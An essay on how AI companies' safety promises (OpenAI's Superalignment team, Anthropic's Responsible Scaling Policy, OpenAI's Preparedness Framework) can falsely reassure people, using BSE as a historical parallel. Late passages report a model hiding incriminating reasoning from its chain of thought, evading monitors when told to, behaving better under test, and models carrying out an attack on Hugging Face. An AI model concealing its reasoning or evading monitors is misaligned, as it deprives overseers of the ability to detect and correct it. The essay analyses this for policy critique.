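Even real safeguards can make people careless. In the early 1970s the United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that aspirin poisonings had not clearly fallen below their earlier trend, and that poisonings from some medicines without such caps had risen. He suspected that parents had become less careful about where they kept medicines, or had left the awkward caps off. But Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the caps had cut young children's deaths from prescription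 medicines by about 45%. Carelessness may have cancelled some of the benefit, but apparently not all of it. A promise of a future safeguard gives no protection in the meantime, so it can't offset the carelessness it causes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A company promises a safeguard that would remove nine-tenths of the risk, but has only a 30% chance of delivering it. A worried government could pass rules that would halve the remaining risk.

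| Risk of disaster | Government passes rules | Government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 5% | 10% |
| Promise | 3.7% | 7.3% |

The promise lowers the risk in both columns. But if it persuades the government that rules are unnecessary, the risk rises from 5% to 7.3%. Officials who mistake the promised safeguard for an existing one will think the risk is only 1%. Relying on the promise instead of the rules would lower the risk only if the company had a better than 56% chance of delivering the safeguard.

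Most Americans already believe that AI companies do too little to prevent harm, so the general public is probably not the main victim of false reassurance. Officials may be more susceptible, because they have little time and a published safety policy gives them a reason not to write a law. Employees may be too, since they can tell themselves that the company will stop if the work becomes too dangerous.

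### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The government appointed a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood. In February 1989 the committee reported that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. That November the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food. In May 1990 John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

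On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it from BSE. Nearly 180 people in Britain have since died of it.

The public inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing a panic. But for years officials cited the Southwood report as proof that beef was safe, when it had given only a provisional opinion. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. People felt betrayed when the truth came out, and they lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks.

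The offal ban was a good safeguard that probably saved many lives. But ministers had presented it as an extra precaution, which also reassured the slaughterhouse workers who had to carry it out and the officials who supervised them. They had little reason to think that anyone's life depended on it. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed as fit to eat.

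The comparison with AI is limited because British ministers played down a danger, while the heads of AI companies say their technology could kill everyone. But a company can be frank about the danger and still reassure people too much about its precautions. One way to judge whether AI companies have done this is to look at what they named, what they promised, what outsiders could check, and what happened when the danger came closer.

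### The Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI warned plainly that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The company said it had no solution for controlling superintelligence. Existing methods relied on people to judge what an AI did, and people could not reliably judge something much cleverer than themselves.

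OpenAI promised a new team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team would try to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, test it thoroughly, and use it to help align more powerful systems. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute [processing power] we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

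Many people took this to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the words "to date" limited it to a fifth of the 2023 amount. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI didn't say how much compute the team would get each year, and outsiders had no way to measure it. The company also didn't commit to stopping if the team failed. In a footnote, it expressed the hope that the findings would in that case let "us and the community plan appropriately".

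In December 2023 the team published a useful experiment in which a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, supervised the training of GPT-4. The setup stood in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with accurate supervision. The team did not claim to have solved the problem.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had never given the team the compute it promised.

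OpenAI continued alignment research elsewhere in the company after closing the team. But outsiders learned that the promised compute had not arrived only because people left and talked. The promise seems to have failed through ordinary competition for resources inside a fast-growing company. Superintelligence was not close in May 2024, and no emergency had forced OpenAI to choose between safety and survival. Such promises probably fail more often through this kind of competition than through the crises people usually imagine.

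### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously, and the policy listed the safeguards it would need. Anthropic also named a more dangerous level, ASL-4, but did not define it, promising to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

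In the policy, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a level, it would stop training more powerful models until it could. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Outsiders could read the policy and the company's reports on its tests, but Anthropic ran most of the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval.

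The first real test of Anthropic's safety policy went fairly well. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to somebody making a biological weapon, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers that block dangerous answers. The safeguards were ready because engineers had known from the policy what to build. Days earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. This may have been a sensible correction, but the company can't expect much credit for meeting a requirement it had just loosened.

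Planning for ASL-4 went worse. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model and never published a full set of ASL-4 safeguards. By February 2026, the company was finding it hard to show that its newest model was below the next thresholds. Part of its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would now delay development only if it both had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold,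 that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards by itself. For example, protecting a model from the best spies of a major power would probably require a government's help.

These are serious reasons, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and critics replied that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as pausing was about to become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

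The new condition is also weak when companies are closely matched. If three such companies all adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three believed that the next model could cause a catastrophe. The rule can require a pause only when one company is well ahead, but competition then gives that company less reason to hurry anyway.

Version 3.0 also added promises of regular risk reports, outside review of them in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals against which Anthropic would grade itself. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also showed that Anthropic had not found a way to make scaling safe, though readers of the 2023 policy could have believed it had. If the old promise was never going to hold, withdrawing it removed some false reassurance, although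 people who had joined or defended Anthropic because of that promise have a fair complaint.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from low to critical in four categories, including cybersecurity. A model was rated "critical" in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software project without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised to continue developing such a model only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "high" or below.

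The 2023 document even includes a worked example in which staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber capability within six months. In the example, OpenAI stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards, and independent auditors confirm them before the company continues to the critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version in April 2025. It lowered the threshold for Critical from all software projects to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model would now reach it. If one did, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written that standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the threshold.

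On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have got that far. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

| What OpenAI had said before any model was Critical | What it did with Astra |
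|---|---|
| It would halt further development until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards (2025) | It paused work that did not meet new security controls and continued work that did |
| It expected to update the framework first (2025) | It said on 18 August that the framework needed extending, and designated Astra under the existing thresholds |
| Independent auditors would confirm the safeguards before development reached Critical (2023 example) | It invited outside testing but judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient |
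| It would need dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed (2023) | It set traps for the model in simulated tests, and Astra did not fall for them |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. The framework probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training and attributed the slower pace to both Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the two-week pause to the attack alone. The company held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

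Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how strictly you read it. On 7 August the company said only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and by the time it was sure, it had described new safeguards and decided that they were good enough. The rule also required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" safeguards, which a company could in principle do quickly. But the same document required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, and extra controls for models that were only forecast to reach Critical. OpenAI paused only some of the work, and someone who had read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected more.

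The safeguards themselves were substantial. OpenAI isolated Astra from the internet more strictly, encrypted copies of the model and monitored everything it did with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In its tests of attempts to get round Astra's restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests inspired by the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after off-limits targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time.

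Finding zero failures in testing can easily reassure people too much. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, 300 tests would all come out clean about 5% of the time. A thousand copies of that model, each doing one task, would misbehave about ten times in total. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

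OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was better at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards for a Critical model, had therefore become less dependable in the first model that needed it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and readers who reached that paragraph would not have been falsely reassured.

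The more serious failure involved models below the Critical threshold. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so models the company rated less dangerous carried it out. OpenAI said that the safeguards it used for released products would have prevented the attack, but its monitoring didn't cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. As with the offal ban, nobody had made sure that the safeguards applied everywhere they were needed.

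Two months after Astra's release, the "Critical" rating was already losing its force. On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Finding such flaws before attackers do helps defenders, but a label that meant the maximum level of concern in 2023 had become part of a product launch. If nothing terrible happens after a few more such launches, people may conclude that Critical models are safe, when all they know is that the safeguards have held so far.

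### In defence of thresholds without safeguards

Companies that name a threshold before they know how to deal with it can fairly reply that a written threshold gives engineers a target. Anthropic's classifiers were ready in 2025 because the company had decided two years earlier what kind of danger they would have to stop. OpenAI also committed to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

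Thresholds also make it possible to show that a company has broken its commitments. Nobody could compare OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 with its earlier promises if it hadn't published any. It would be perverse if a company with no safety policy got better press than one that wrote a policy and fell short of it. Not every revision weakens a policy, either. OpenAI's new definition of Critical is easier to trigger than the old one, and a developer that refused to change a definition from 2023 would be ignoring three years of evidence.

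Publication can also give outsiders some legal leverage, since California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released a coding model in February. The framework's wording is part of the problem. It requires safeguards against misalignment for widespread internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but a neighbouring passage connects the danger to a separate ability to act alone for long periods, so readers can disagree about whether a model without that ability needs the safeguards. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises.

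The defence is convincing for thresholds that come with a serious effort to find safeguards and a way for outsiders to track its progress. It is weak for the Superalignment promise, which gave outsiders no way to track progress and, if Fortune's sources are right, lacked much of the serious effort too.

### What would make the promises dependable

Three features would do the most to keep people from mistaking a promise for a remedy: outside verification, dated milestones, and a stated default if nobody finds a remedy. None of the promises had all three.

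| Promise | Who could check it | Deadline | If there was no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Four years for both the research and the compute, with nothing due sooner | Share findings so that others could plan |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Readers of Anthropic's own reports | Before a model reached the next level | Pause |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Readers of its reports, with outside review in some cases | Regular reports and dated goals | Delay only with a significant lead and a significant risk |
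| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Outside testers, when OpenAI thought it necessary and feasible | Before a model reached Critical | Halt until OpenAI specified safeguards |

Outside verification has improved since the summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its unreleased models, training data and researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work the company had to pause in August. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Evaluators with this kind of access could have reported within months that the Superalignment team was short of compute. But they can only report what they find and can't stop a training run. OpenAI chose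 them and can presumably decline to renew their agreements, so their reports will be more convincing if some of them reflect badly on the company.

A useful milestone has a date and a number. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment research over four years. It could have promised to publish the share every three months, and two reports by the end of 2023 would have shown whether it was on course. Capability thresholds are harder to date because nobody knows when a model will reach them, but a company can still set a date for finishing the safeguards. If it misses that date, the public learns about the delay before the dangerous model exists.

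A default matters most when the search for a remedy fails. A company that promises "We will pause until an outside panel agrees that the safeguards work" tells people more about what to expect than one that says "we hope to plan appropriately." A company can still rewrite its default when the time comes, as Anthropic did, but this would be harder if weaker rules took effect only six months after they were announced. A company could not then relax a safeguard in the same week that a new model failed to meet it. Stricter rules could still apply at once. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt such a delay now without their rivals' consent, although it would be stronger as a law.

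By late 2026 OpenAI was moving towards some of these ideas. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its ideal was the "safety case", the structured, evidence-based argument that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, but it admitted that AI was far from that standard.

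Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of capability limits and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It argued that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals, the same problem that led Anthropic to give up its pledge.

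The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Outsiders with access to a model can check this number, so it is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether the model is "Critical". But perplexity measures general ability, not danger, so somebody still has to decide which safeguards each level requires. One test of the proposal is whether it would have blocked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor.
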